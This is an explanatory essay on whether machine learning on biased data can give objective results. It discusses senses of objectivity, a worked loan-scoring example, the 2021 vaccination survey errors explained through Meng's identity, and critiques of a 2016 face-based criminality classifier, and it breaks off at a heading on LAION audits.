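# Whether machine learning on biased data can produce objective results

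## What it means to call a machine's output objective

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program from examples. An engineer can give a computer the records of many past borrowers, and the computer derives a rule for telling good borrowers from bad ones, which the engineer would otherwise have to write. Lenders, employers, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use such rules to score people, and chatbots are built with related methods. Annabel Manley (2020), in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making*, lists the reasons organisations usually give for adopting these rules: lower costs, fewer inconsistencies, and a "neutral" process that avoids claims of bias. Defenders of the claim to neutrality hold that a result is objective because a computer drew it from a large body of data and nobody's opinion entered into it. Critics answer that the data record what a society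 has done, including its prejudice, and that people designed the program.

In Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), 58% of US adults thought that programs will always carry their designers' biases, while 40% thought that programs could make decisions free of human bias. Half of those aged 18 to 29 thought unbiased decisions were possible, compared with 34% of those aged 50 and over. Popular Science's *Algorithms aren’t all created equal* criticized the question for not distinguishing programs whose rules a person writes from "black-box" ones.

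A newer poll, YouGov (2026), asked 1,099 US adult citizens about artificial intelligence by name between 31 March and 2 April 2026. It found that 32% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 56% trusted it not much or not at all. The wording differs too much from the 2018 question to show a trend. The differences between the answers are more useful. While 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, only 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions. Ten per cent thought AI was better than professionals at judging court cases, and 57% thought it was worse. Many people seem to trust AI on facts but not to judge court cases, and the word "objective" does not distinguish between the two.

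### Four senses of the word

The idea that a machine is objective because it has no opinions is older than the computer. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces it through scientific atlases, the picture books that train anatomists, botanists and astronomers to see what matters in their field. Eighteenth-century atlas makers chose or drew a typical specimen and took pride in the judgment this required. Nineteenth-century atlas makers came to distrust that judgment and used photographs and self-recording instruments to keep it out. Daston and Galison call this new ideal mechanical objectivity. The camera appealed to them more because it seemed to remove human intervention than because of the likeness it produced, since a painting in colour often resembled its subject better than an early photograph did. Atlas makers valued machines for their "freedom from will" and their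 lack of theoretical knowledge.

Offices had their own version, with a fixed rule in place of the camera. Theodore Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that experts bind themselves to impersonal numerical rules when other people distrust them. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936 the law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs, and opponents such as railways and electricity companies began disputing its figures in detail. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, calculated benefits by different methods and got contradictory results. The dispute lasted more than a decade and helped push the government towards uniform methods. In Porter's account, economists who apply such methods hold real power because everyone assumes they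 add nothing of their own.

Keeping personal judgment out is only one thing people mean by objectivity. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes eight meanings and argues that none of them reduces to another. Four senses matter most for judging machines.

Consistency means that the same rule is applied to every case in the same way, no matter who applies it. Douglas calls this procedural objectivity and gives the example of a multiple-choice exam, where any marker using the same key will arrive at the same score. The scores would be just as consistent if the key contained a mistake.

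Accuracy means that the output matches facts that do not depend on who is judging. Nobody can check this match without relying on human knowledge, so Douglas looks for practical signs of accuracy. One is that people can use the result as a reliable tool, as scientists use electrons to make images of other things. Another is that independent lines of evidence support the same answer, as when a bird's colouring and song both indicate the same species.

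Value-freedom means that no moral, political or commercial preference shaped the output. People often use the same term for two weaker demands. A detached reasoner does not treat wishes as evidence, but may still have reasons to fear one kind of mistake more than another. A neutral reasoner takes a balanced position among competing values, which is different from having none. Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* distinguishes algorithms that happen to contain values, for example because their makers wanted profits, from algorithms that would contain values even if a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests had built them. Philosophers disagree about whether full value-freedom is possible or desirable.

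Finally, agreement means that people with different standpoints accept the output after scrutiny. Different standpoints matter because like-minded people can share a blind spot and never find it. In a Pew Research Center survey, judgments of fairness varied between racial and ethnic groups. A quarter of white respondents thought an automated personal finance score would be fair to consumers, compared with 45% of Black and 47% of Hispanic respondents. The pattern was different for a score used in parole hearings, which 61% of Black respondents called unfair, compared with 49% of white and 38% of Hispanic respondents. These were first reactions to a brief description, so they fall well short of scrutiny.

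All four senses come in degrees, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. The public sees this too. In the same survey, 54% expected the finance score to be effective at identifying good customers, but only 32% thought it fair.

### From a question to a decision

One respondent, a man of 80, objected to finance scores because "someone has made a decision about the relevance of certain data". We can say fairly exactly where such decisions are made. A bank that wants a program to handle applications for personal loans, for instance, will use supervised learning, in which every example comes with its answer.

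The bank has a vague wish to lend to good customers, and somebody has to turn that into a target, a quantity a computer can predict. One manager suggests "falls 90 days behind within two years". Another would rather predict profit, which can rank customers differently, since a customer who often pays late, with fees, may earn the bank more than one who clears the debt early. Either target is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the bank cares about. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) describes the same problem at universities that predict "student success", which could mean grades, salary after graduation or the respect of fellow students. Suppose the bank chooses the 90-day target.

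Staff next choose the examples, deciding which years and branches to draw on and which facts about each borrower to include, such as income, existing debts, time in the current job and perhaps the postcode. The bank knows how its borrowers behaved, but no choice of records can show what the applicants it refused would have done, because it never lent to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

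A label is the recorded answer for an example, in this case "defaulted" or "repaid". Most loans are easy to label. But when a borrower loses her job and the bank rewrites her loan on easier terms on day 80, whether it counts as a default depends on a clerk's decision or a rule in a manual.

The computer then needs a measure of error, called the loss function. A common one takes the model's estimated chance of default, p, and the actual outcome, y, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and adds up (p − y)² over all the past loans. This treats errors in both directions alike. The bank might instead decide that underestimating a defaulter's risk is five times as bad as overestimating a repayer's, and multiply the loss on every defaulted loan by five. If one in ten borrowers with identical records defaulted, the estimate that gives the smallest loss under equal weights is 10%. With a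 weight of w on defaults and a default rate of q, the best estimate is wq / (wq + 1 − q), so a weight of five raises the estimate for the same borrowers, with the same records, to about 36%.

Some real systems contain such weights. Manley describes a tool built by the University of Cambridge and Durham Constabulary, an English police force. Its makers gave more weight to "dangerous errors", such as granting bail to someone who goes on to reoffend violently, than to "cautious errors", such as denying bail to someone who would not have reoffended. The resulting model makes around twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. Leaving the weights equal is also a decision. The entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that when a minority supplies few of the examples, equal weights can lead a model to fit the majority well and the minority poorly.

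Fitting is the part the computer does alone. It repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until the loss stops falling. Engineers choose the type of model beforehand, and afterward they test it on loans they held back from the fitting.

The model outputs a score, p, the estimated probability of default, and the bank still has to choose a threshold. Suppose the bank keeps the equal weights, earns $600 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,400 on a default. Lending then pays when (1 − p) × 600 is greater than p × 5,400, or when p is below 10%. A credit union with the same model and the same costs might count turning away a sound borrower as a further harm, worth $750. It would replace the 600 with 1,350 and lend when p is below 20%. The credit union would therefore lend to an applicant with a score of 15%, whom the bank would refuse.

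Last, whoever uses the model decides whether a bad score means refusal or review by a loan officer, who may rely on the score too heavily or ignore it. Someone also has to decide where to use the model and for how long. Fazelpour and Danks warn that a model of student success from a small private university in the United States may not work at a large public one in China. A loan model can also become unreliable over time, because borrowers behave differently in a recession than in a recovery.

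### Statistical bias and social bias

Suppose the bank built its model on recession loans and is still using it three years into the recovery. The model now overstates every applicant's chance of default by about three percentage points. This is statistical bias, a systematic gap between an estimate and the true quantity that more data of the same kind does not remove. If the extra refusals fall evenly on every group of applicants, the bank loses good business but does not treat any group worse than another.

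Social bias is a morally objectionable, systematic disadvantage to a group, and it can occur even when there is no statistical error. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university where racism holds minority students back. Its records accurately show that these students succeed less often than otherwise similar students, and a model fitted to the records will correctly predict the same for future minority students. If the university uses this prediction to reject such applicants, it penalizes them for its own failing, and comparing predictions with outcomes would not reveal the problem. If it used the same prediction to decide who gets extra support, those students might benefit. The social bias therefore depends partly on how the institution uses the prediction, and inspecting the mathematics alone can miss it.

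### The case for objectivity

A defender of machine judgment would begin by comparing the model with a person, the usual alternative. Manley, who is no enthusiast, thinks the limited research indicates that machine learning is less biased than human decision makers, though far from free of bias. Fazelpour and Danks accept that even a biased algorithm can be better than the practice it replaces. Even if a model is better than people, a defender needs four further claims to show that its output is objective.

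Calling a machine's output objective can mean that the machine applies the same rule to everyone. Two applicants with the same income, debts and history get the same score, regardless of branch, time or family connections at head office. The Corps of Engineers lacked such a rule on the Kings River. Uniformity also matters to people who fear the discretion of officials. In the 2018 survey, one in ten of those who accepted risk scores in parole decisions said they did so because the scores would be fairer and less biased than the current system. An 81-year-old man thought that objective criteria would probably make many Black prisoners eligible for parole.

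Another claim is that the data are facts. A borrower either fell 90 days behind or did not, and the bank recorded which, often years before anyone thought of building a model. Johnson calls this picture "Dragnet objectivity", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Louise Antony, who took it from a television detective known for wanting just the facts. Johnson thinks this ideal is impossible, but she sees why it makes algorithms look better than people, because they work from records, without speculation or emotional interest in the case. If the claim is true, it is a reason to think the output is accurate.

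Another argument for calling the output objective is the amount of data behind it. A loan officer remembers a few hundred borrowers, and remembers the spectacular failures best. A large bank has records of millions. As records accumulate, chance errors shrink, and one clerk's grudge or typing mistake has little effect. Manley acknowledges that large datasets also let these methods detect subtler patterns than conventional analysis can. And because the records come from many people in many places, no single person's experience dominates the result, which should make it easier for people who differ to accept.

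The remaining claim, that no person intervenes, is the one that bears on value-freedom. Fazelpour and Danks describe and dispute a similar claim, which they call the neutrality thesis. It holds that algorithms are only mathematical objects and can no more be biased than a hammer can, although someone may use either in a biased way. Nineteenth-century scientists said much the same about the camera. Once the bank has fitted its model, the score follows by arithmetic from the application form, and nobody at the bank can raise or lower it for a particular applicant. The managers did choose a target, a set of weights and a threshold, but they chose them for all applicants at once, before any of these people had applied, so they could not have been favouring one of them.

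## Large samples that misled: the 2021 surveys of COVID-19 vaccination

The bank's defender also argued that millions of loan records are more reliable than one officer's memory. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, made a bolder version of this argument in *The End of Theory* (2008). He thought that anyone who could measure what people do on a large enough scale didn't need theories of why they do it. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," he wrote. His example was Google, which ranked web pages by the links between them without knowing what the pages were about. In a radio interview on WNYC Studios' *Search and Destroy*, Anderson took back the word "obsolete", which his headline had applied to the scientific method. He still held that correlation is enough to act on and that theory can follow some day.

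danah boyd and Kate Crawford replied in *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012) that bigger data are not always better data. A researcher can collect millions of tweets and still learn little about the public, because Twitter's users are not a representative sample of it and many of them never post.

Large datasets had produced wrong results before the 2021 vaccination surveys. In 1936, the magazine The Literary Digest collected 2.3 million questionnaires and predicted the wrong winner of the US presidential election, while George Gallup predicted the right one with a much smaller poll (Glauner, Valtchev and State, 2018, *Impact of Biases in Big Data*). Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from what people typed into Google's search engine. In February 2013 it predicted more than twice as many flu-like illnesses as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported.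 *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) cites Google Flu Trends as a forerunner of its own case, in which three surveys asked US adults whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine.

### Three surveys and an official count

Pollsters can rarely check a survey against the true figure, but they could for vaccination in 2021 because state and local offices reported first doses to the CDC. The CDC published a running total and corrected it as late reports came in. None of the three surveys used that total to adjust its own figures.

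| Survey | Responses | Who received an invitation | Main weighting variables | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook (Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group, with Facebook) | about 250,000 a week | a random sample of active Facebook users | age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Household Pulse (US Census Bureau) | about 75,000 a wave | a random sample of households with a known email address or mobile number | age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 points |
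| Axios–Ipsos (the polling firm Ipsos, for the news site Axios) | about 1,000 a wave | members of a panel that Ipsos recruits by post | age, gender, race, education, region, income, often party | 4.2 points |

The official count may have been slightly off. If it was wrong by up to 5% in either direction, the Facebook survey's error was between 14 and 20 percentage points and the Axios–Ipsos survey's was between 1 and 7, so the Facebook survey was still much less accurate.

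The large surveys' estimates also looked more certain. By the usual formula, a survey with 250,000 responses has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, but the Facebook survey's estimate was off by about eighty times that. The Axios–Ipsos survey had wider margins, which contained the official figure in ten of its eleven waves.

The estimates were too high partly because of who answered. In late March, adults with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of the population but only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. In the Census Bureau's survey, 39% of this group had received a dose, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees, so a sample with too few less educated people will contain too many vaccinated people. Education can't fully explain the error, because the Census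 Bureau weighted by education and race and its estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence also played a part. Neither of the large surveys asked about party or weighted by area within a state.

Ipsos recruited more carefully, drawing its panel from a list of postal addresses and giving tablets and internet access to people who had none at home. Only 21 of the about 1,000 respondents in one March wave came from this offline group, yet dropping them raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted that wave using age and gender alone, to imitate the Facebook survey's simpler scheme. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high at the time, so most of the difference existed before weighting.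 Small samples don't guarantee accuracy either. Two of the three other small and medium-sized online surveys that the researchers checked also missed the official figure.

### Meng's identity

One of the study's co-authors, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, had already worked out the arithmetic. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the gap between a sample average and the population average is always the product of three numbers:

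error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people's answers differ. If everyone had the same answer, σ would be zero and one respondent would be enough. For a yes-or-no question, σ is at most 0.5, which it reaches when the population is evenly split.

The middle term, quantity, depends on the share of the population that answered, n/N, where n is the number of people who answered and N is the size of the population. The term falls to zero when everyone answers. A quarter of a million responses would include nearly everyone in a medium-sized city but only about one in a thousand US adults.

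Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation, and it measures data quality. It is the correlation between two variables, R and G, across all adults in the country. R is 1 if the survey recorded a person's answer and 0 if it did not, and G is 1 if the person has had a dose and 0 if not. The correlation is positive when vaccinated people are more likely than unvaccinated people to answer.

The identity is pure algebra. The ratio f = n/N is the population average of R. The sample average of G equals the population average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. This covariance is the correlation of R and G multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that standard deviation by f gives √((1 − f)/f), or √((N − n)/n).

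The calculation for the Facebook survey in May 2021 uses an N of 255 million adults, an n of 250,000, an error of 0.17 and a σ of 0.5. The middle term is √1,019, or about 31.9, and ρ is 0.17 / (31.9 × 0.5), or about 0.011.

The correlation of 0.011 is small because almost nobody answered, vaccinated or not, but it reflects a large difference in response rates. If half of all adults had received a dose, a 17-point overestimate means the sample was 67% vaccinated, so vaccinated adults were about twice as likely to be in it. Roughly 1.3 in every thousand vaccinated adults answered, compared with 0.65 in every thousand unvaccinated adults.

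Meng measures the worth of such a survey by its effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample, drawn by lottery from the whole population, that would have the same typical error. A random sample of m people is typically off by σ/√m. With σ = 0.5, an error of 0.17 corresponds to an m of about 9. Bradley and colleagues, whose calculation accounts for the weights, put the Facebook survey's effective sample size below 10 in April.

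More responses of the same kind would not have made the estimate more accurate. If Facebook had sent out twice as many invitations and vaccinated people had still been twice as likely to answer, the sample would still have been 67% vaccinated. In the identity, the middle term would have shrunk by a factor of about √2 and ρ would have grown by the same factor, leaving the error unchanged. The published margin of error, which was already misleading, would have narrowed and made the wrong estimate look more certain.

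A lottery avoids the problem because a person's chance of selection is unrelated to their answer. It keeps ρ at around 1/√N, where N is the population size, or about 0.00006 for US adults. The Facebook survey's ρ was about 170 times larger, so its error was about 170 times what a lottery with as many respondents would typically produce. Because 1/√N shrinks as the population grows, the same ρ produces a larger error, relative to a lottery's, in a large country than in a small one.

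Nobody can calculate ρ from the survey alone, because everyone in the sample has an R of 1 and there is no one to compare them with. The error became known only because the CDC had a separate count.

### From survey answers to a model's errors

Meng's identity holds for any number that can be calculated for each member of a population, including a model's loss. For the bank's finished loan model, G is each applicant's loss, (p − y)². When the bank tests the model, it sees the average loss over the loans in its files, but it wants to know the average over everyone who applies. The gap between the two averages is again the product of three terms: the correlation between being on file and the loss, √((N − n)/n), and the standard deviation of the loss.

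Suppose 100,000 people apply and the bank lends to 60,000 of them. The model's average loss is 0.08 for these borrowers, but it would have been 0.18 for the other 40,000, because applicants like them were rare in the training data. The average over all applicants is 0.12, so a test on borrowers alone understates the loss by a third. If the standard deviation of the loss is 0.2, the correlation between receiving a loan and the model's loss is about −0.24. If the bank lends by the same rule to the same kinds of applicants for ten years, it will have records of 600,000 borrowers, but the test will still understate the loss by a third.

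This reasoning holds for one fixed model at a time. Training compares many candidate models, each with its own losses and therefore its own correlation, so the candidate with the lowest loss on the records may not have the lowest loss on the applicants. Meng's paper covers population averages and leaves predictions about individuals, which he considers harder, to a sequel. Still, *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) uses his three terms to explain how extra training data can make a model worse, and *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) applies them to the image collections engineers use to test classifiers.

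### What the surveys could still do

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two members of the Delphi Group, answered an earlier draft of the criticism, which had put their survey's effective sample size at 20. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination and that size does not guarantee accuracy, but object that their critics judged it by a purpose it did not have. They had designed it in the spring of 2020 to detect sudden rises in symptoms in particular counties within days, which required tens of thousands of responses a day. A steady bias matters much less for this purpose because it does not hide a sudden rise. Bradley and colleagues note, however, that the Delphi Group did publish estimates of overall vaccine uptake.

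Officials might also want to rank the fifty states to decide where to send help, and a random sample of twenty people is too small for that. Reinhart and Tibshirani simulated random samples and found that matching the survey's ranking would take nearly 4,000 respondents on 27 March, close to the survey's worst date, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. For this task, the survey was equivalent to a random sample much smaller than its 250,000 responses, but hundreds of times larger than the headline figure implied.

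They also show that ρ can rise while people's willingness to answer stays the same. In their example, one half of the population is four times as likely to answer as the other half, and twice as likely to have had a dose. When 20% of the more responsive half and 10% of the other half are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey finds 18%. When those figures reach 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the survey finds 72%, so the error grows from 3 points to 12. This is a good reason not to use ρ to judge the quality of a survey's methods, as Bradley and colleagues concede. The example supports the claim about trends less well, because the survey reports a rise of 54 points when the real rise was 45.

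Another objection is that some survey errors don't depend on who answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine an interviewer who visits a perfectly random sample and is so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. Anyone who calculated ρ from the error would get a large value and wrongly blame the sampling. The real surveys differed in their wording. Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Unvaccinated people may have found it easier to be honest when they could say that a relative had received it. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this only as a possibility, since nobody had compared the wordings on the same population. The objection doesn't change the effective sample size of about 9, which depends only on the size of the error. But we don't know how much of the 17-point error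 came from who answered and how much from false answers. In machine learning, these correspond to unrepresentative examples and wrong labels.

The Facebook survey also ran in India, where Yang, Dempsey and colleagues tested its accuracy on several questions in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023). About 40% of Indian adults were active on Facebook, and three-quarters of those users were men. Even after weighting, 74% of the sample had at least a college education, compared with 13% of the population. Between May and September 2021, the survey collected about 25,000 responses a week and typically overestimated vaccination by 39 percentage points. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people by the polling organisation CVoter overestimated it by 16 points. The effective sample sizes were only 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for the CVoter survey.

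The Facebook survey estimated weekly changes in vaccination much more accurately than the overall rate. In India, its median error for weekly change was 0.3 percentage points, and its effective sample size rose to about 1,900. Yang and colleagues could check the gap between men and women only in the United States, where the effective sample size was about 2,000 for the gap, compared with 7 for the overall rate, although the survey underestimated the gap. Subtracting one biased estimate from another removes much of the bias they share, but the rest can accumulate. In the United States, the median error in the weekly change was 0.7 percentage points, which would add up to about ten points over fourteen weeks.

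Election polls have a similar problem. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's identity to the Cooperative Election Study, which interviewed 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The study's staff choose respondents who resemble randomly drawn adults in traits such as gender and race. The sample still under-represented Donald Trump's voters, with an average ρ of −0.0030 after adjusting for turnout, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. Chooi calculated that the 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth about 19 randomly chosen ones for estimating Trump's share of the state's vote.

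Chooi calculated that number from unweighted answers, because the study's weights draw on the election result and would hide the error he is looking for. It therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of a forecast that a pollster had weighted before publication. The Texas respondents also include people who were unsure or did not plan to vote, which lowers Trump's share. And the calculation appears to use one average correlation, 0.0044 in size, for every state. Dividing the sampled share in Texas, 0.00037, by 0.0044² gives 19, and the same calculation gives Wyoming's 88 respondents an effective sample size of 17. The figure therefore describes a typical error better than it describes the error in Texas. The evidence for the underestimate itself is stronger, since it appears in every state among confirmed voters. It also remains among all respondents if every "not sure" answer goes to Trump.

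### When more data does help

When a sample is chosen by lottery, more data helps in the way Anderson expected, and the typical error falls in proportion to 1/√n. Large samples are also necessary for fine detail, because a survey of 1,000 people has on average only 20 in each state. If the bank lent to a few hundred applicants chosen by lottery from those it would normally refuse, it would learn more about that group from their repayments than from another decade of ordinary loans.

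Volume also helps when the records cover nearly everyone. The CDC's count was an enormous dataset and not a random sample, but it could serve as the benchmark because it left out so few doses. Anderson's example of Google works for a similar reason. A search engine ranks the pages it has collected, so the sample and the population are the same.

More data can also make up for random errors. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), a paper on training language models, gives the classical result that if a random fraction η of yes-or-no labels is wrong, the data are as informative as a clean set (1 − 2η)² times the size. With a tenth of the labels wrong, that is 64%, so about 56% more data makes up the loss. Collecting more of the same records can't make up for a group of people who never appear in them.

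The benefit of more data depends on what the added data contain. In *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (2026), a model of how phone screens change improved steadily as its training set grew from 37,000 examples to 240,000. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), quadrupling the training data helped image models much less, because the new pictures were of the same kind as the old. Accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% on combinations of features that were missing from training, and a greater variety of combinations helped more. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that when high-quality text was scarce, adding lower-quality text worked better than repeating the high-quality text. Quality mattered more when high-quality text was more plentiful.

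Knowing a sample's bias can improve an estimate more than any realistic increase in the sample's size. Chooi estimates that the election study would need about 130,000 respondents in Pennsylvania alone to be as accurate as 1,000 randomly chosen ones. He then corrected the 2024 answers with the average ρ from 2016, using only information available before the vote. This reduced the typical error in Trump's state-by-state share from 13 points to 5 with no extra interviews. The correction worked because Trump's voters were missing from the sample to a similar degree in both years, and it could fail at the next election if that changes.

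## Labelling faces as criminal: a 2016 classifier and web-scale image models

The CDC's count exposed the error in the vaccination surveys. Many classifiers get no such outside check, because their makers test them only on data from the same collection they were trained on. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, engineers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, built a classifier that sorted men into criminals and non-criminals by their faces, and tested it this way. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) contains their paper and their answer to its critics.

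"Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images" used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without beards or scars. The 1,126 men labelled "non-criminals" included waiters, taxi drivers and professors, and a program collected their photographs from the internet. The photographs of the 730 "criminals" came from the police. The authorities had published 330 of them as pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest in confidence. The paper's abstract describes all 730 men as convicted criminals, although a wanted suspect may never have stood trial.

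Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels and evened out the lighting. They split the photographs into ten parts and tested the classifiers on each part after training them on the other nine. The best classifier, a neural network that learns patterns directly from pixels, classified 89.5% of the held-out faces correctly. Always answering "non-criminal" would have scored 61%. The criminals' upper lips were more curved and the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth was narrower, each by roughly a fifth. Their eyes were slightly closer together.

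Wu and Zhang say they had expected the experiment to refute the idea that faces reveal character. They trusted the result partly because no person had judged the faces. Unlike a human judge, they wrote, a classifier has "no biases whatsoever" from past experience, race, religion or politics, and is not affected by poor sleep. They are right that a classifier is consistent, since it always gives the same answer for the same photograph. But whether its answers are accurate and free of value judgements also depends on where the photographs and labels came from.

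### What differed between the photographs

In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov called the work a revival of physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from faces, and of the racism that went with it. They and other critics also raised objections to the data that don't depend on that history. The two groups of photographs came from different sources, so a classifier could tell them apart without learning anything about crime.

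Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a university course, points out that people choose portraits for company websites to make a good impression, while police don't choose photographs for that purpose. Smiling straightens the upper lip and widens the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth, so it would produce the two largest differences that Wu and Zhang measured. In the six sample photographs they published, the criminals frown and the non-criminals smile faintly. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* adds that the criminals wore T-shirts and the non-criminals wore suits. Six photographs are a small sample, but according to Calling Bullshit, the average faces that Wu and Zhang computed from each group show the same expressions.

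The labels had a separate problem because people decide who is convicted. Research on jury trials, mostly in the United States, suggests that unattractive defendants are more likely to be found guilty. If Chinese judges have a similar prejudice, a classifier could learn which faces courts tend to convict, even if everyone were photographed in the same room with the same expression.

Wu and Zhang answered some of these points well. They had cropped out the collars and excluded obvious smiles before training. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the average non-criminal faces, only a more relaxed look. But a relaxed look is still an expression, and they acknowledged not controlling for such faint ones. They also could not control for social class, and expected that doing so would lower the accuracy. They called their treatment of convictions as the truth "a serious oversight".

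They also opposed any practical use of the classifier, and gave a calculation to show why. It flagged 89% of the criminals and 7% of the non-criminals, and they put the share of people who are criminals at 0.36%. Among 100,000 men, it would then flag 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the 99,640 others, so a flagged man would have only a 4.4% chance of being a criminal. Even that figure assumes that the classifier works as well on the public as it did on the collected photographs. If it has only learned to recognize where a photograph came from, the chance that a flagged man is a criminal stays at 0.36%.

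In the original paper, Wu and Zhang say that their results establish the validity of inferring criminality from faces. In their reply, they describe a different aim, saying they only wanted to know whether a machine could learn to form humanlike first impressions. For that, they should have labelled the faces with people's impressions of them, and police records would have been unnecessary.

Their best argument is that if experts made sure legal decisions did not depend on a defendant's looks, a machine trained with those decisions as labels would be more objective than a human judge. That may well be true, but the objectivity would come largely from the people who made the decisions.

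### How a wrong classifier passes its test

Suppose that criminals and non-criminals look exactly alike, but that 90% of the non-criminals look relaxed in their website portraits and 90% of the criminals look tense in their police photographs. The classifier learns to treat a tense mouth as a sign of crime because doing so reduces its loss on the training photographs. When the engineer tests it on photographs held back from training, it is still right 90% of the time, because those photographs come from the same two sources.

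Suppose a police force tries the classifier on passport photographs, for which everyone has to keep a straight face. If 90% of criminals and 90% of everyone else look tense in them, the classifier flags 90% of both groups. Statisticians call a feature like the tense mouth a confounder when it accompanies the label in the data for reasons unrelated to what the researcher wants to measure. Held-out photographs can reveal that a classifier has memorized its training examples, but they can't reveal the confounder, because they contain it too.

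The same limit applies to a check that Wu and Zhang considered important. They gave the faces random labels, found that their classifiers did no better than chance, and concluded that the original result reflected a real difference between the groups. It probably did, but shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the face and the source of the photograph. They also added visual noise to hide any traces of particular cameras. The neural network's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.9%, while classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the mouth lost two to six percentage points. The accuracy that remained makes cameras unlikely to explain the whole result, but it does not rule out expression, because the corners of the mouth move when someone smiles.

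Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, deliberately built a misleading classifier. They took 1,721 police mugshots and the same number of photographs from a standard face collection, labelled the mugshots criminal and the other photographs non-criminal, and trained a simple classifier on 60% of the images. It classified 95.86% of the rest correctly. They then tested it on 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them criminal.

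They were responding to a 2020 paper by Hashemi and Hall that had reported 97% accuracy. All of that paper's criminals came from one set of mugshots, which had been printed and then digitized with a single model of camera. The non-criminals were photographs of live people from five other collections, in a different file format, and Hashemi and Hall had converted them from colour to grey. Hashemi and Hall mentioned such differences but thought they had contributed only slightly to the result. The journal later retracted the paper, but according to McGill University this was because the researchers had not sought ethics approval, not because of the photographs.

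Bowyer and colleagues suggest that journals reject any study of this kind in which the photographs for each label come from a different source. A more convincing test would use identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two people cropped from the same group photograph. They mention one study in which people judged photographs that all came from a single source. The participants did slightly better than chance, and the researchers concluded that things other than the face probably explained much of that result.

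They doubt that better photographs would make the idea work, because nobody can say what the correct labels would be. Five pictures of one man might show him before he thinks of a crime, after he decides to commit it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. Anyone labelling them would have to decide when his face became a criminal's. The label can also change while the face stays the same, as when a US state legalizes marijuana. A mugshot records an arrest, which is not proof of a crime.

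### How an image model puts a word to a face

A collection of hundreds of millions of web images still depends on human choices, as the 1,856 hand-picked photographs did. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million images from the web, each with the text that a website attached to it, and its successor LAION-2B-en has 2.3 billion. As the vaccination surveys showed, size alone does not make a collection representative. The makers of both collections also kept only the pairs of image and text that an existing model scored above a similarity threshold, which they set by hand.

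Engineers use these image-caption pairs to train CLIP models, a type that OpenAI introduced. One part of a CLIP model turns an image into a list of numbers, and another turns a text into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both parts so that an image gets a list similar to its caption's and different from those of other captions. The captions take the place of labels such as "criminal" or "doctor".

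To classify a face, a user writes several sentences, such as "A photo of a criminal" and "A photo of a human being". The model measures how similar the image's list of numbers is to each sentence's list, multiplies the similarities by 100 and converts them into shares that add up to one, even if none of the sentences fits the image well. Small differences in similarity become large differences in share. If the similarity is 0.24 for "criminal" and 0.22 for "human being", the share for "criminal" is e², or about 7.4, times as large. With only these two sentences, "criminal" would get 88%.

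### The LAION audits

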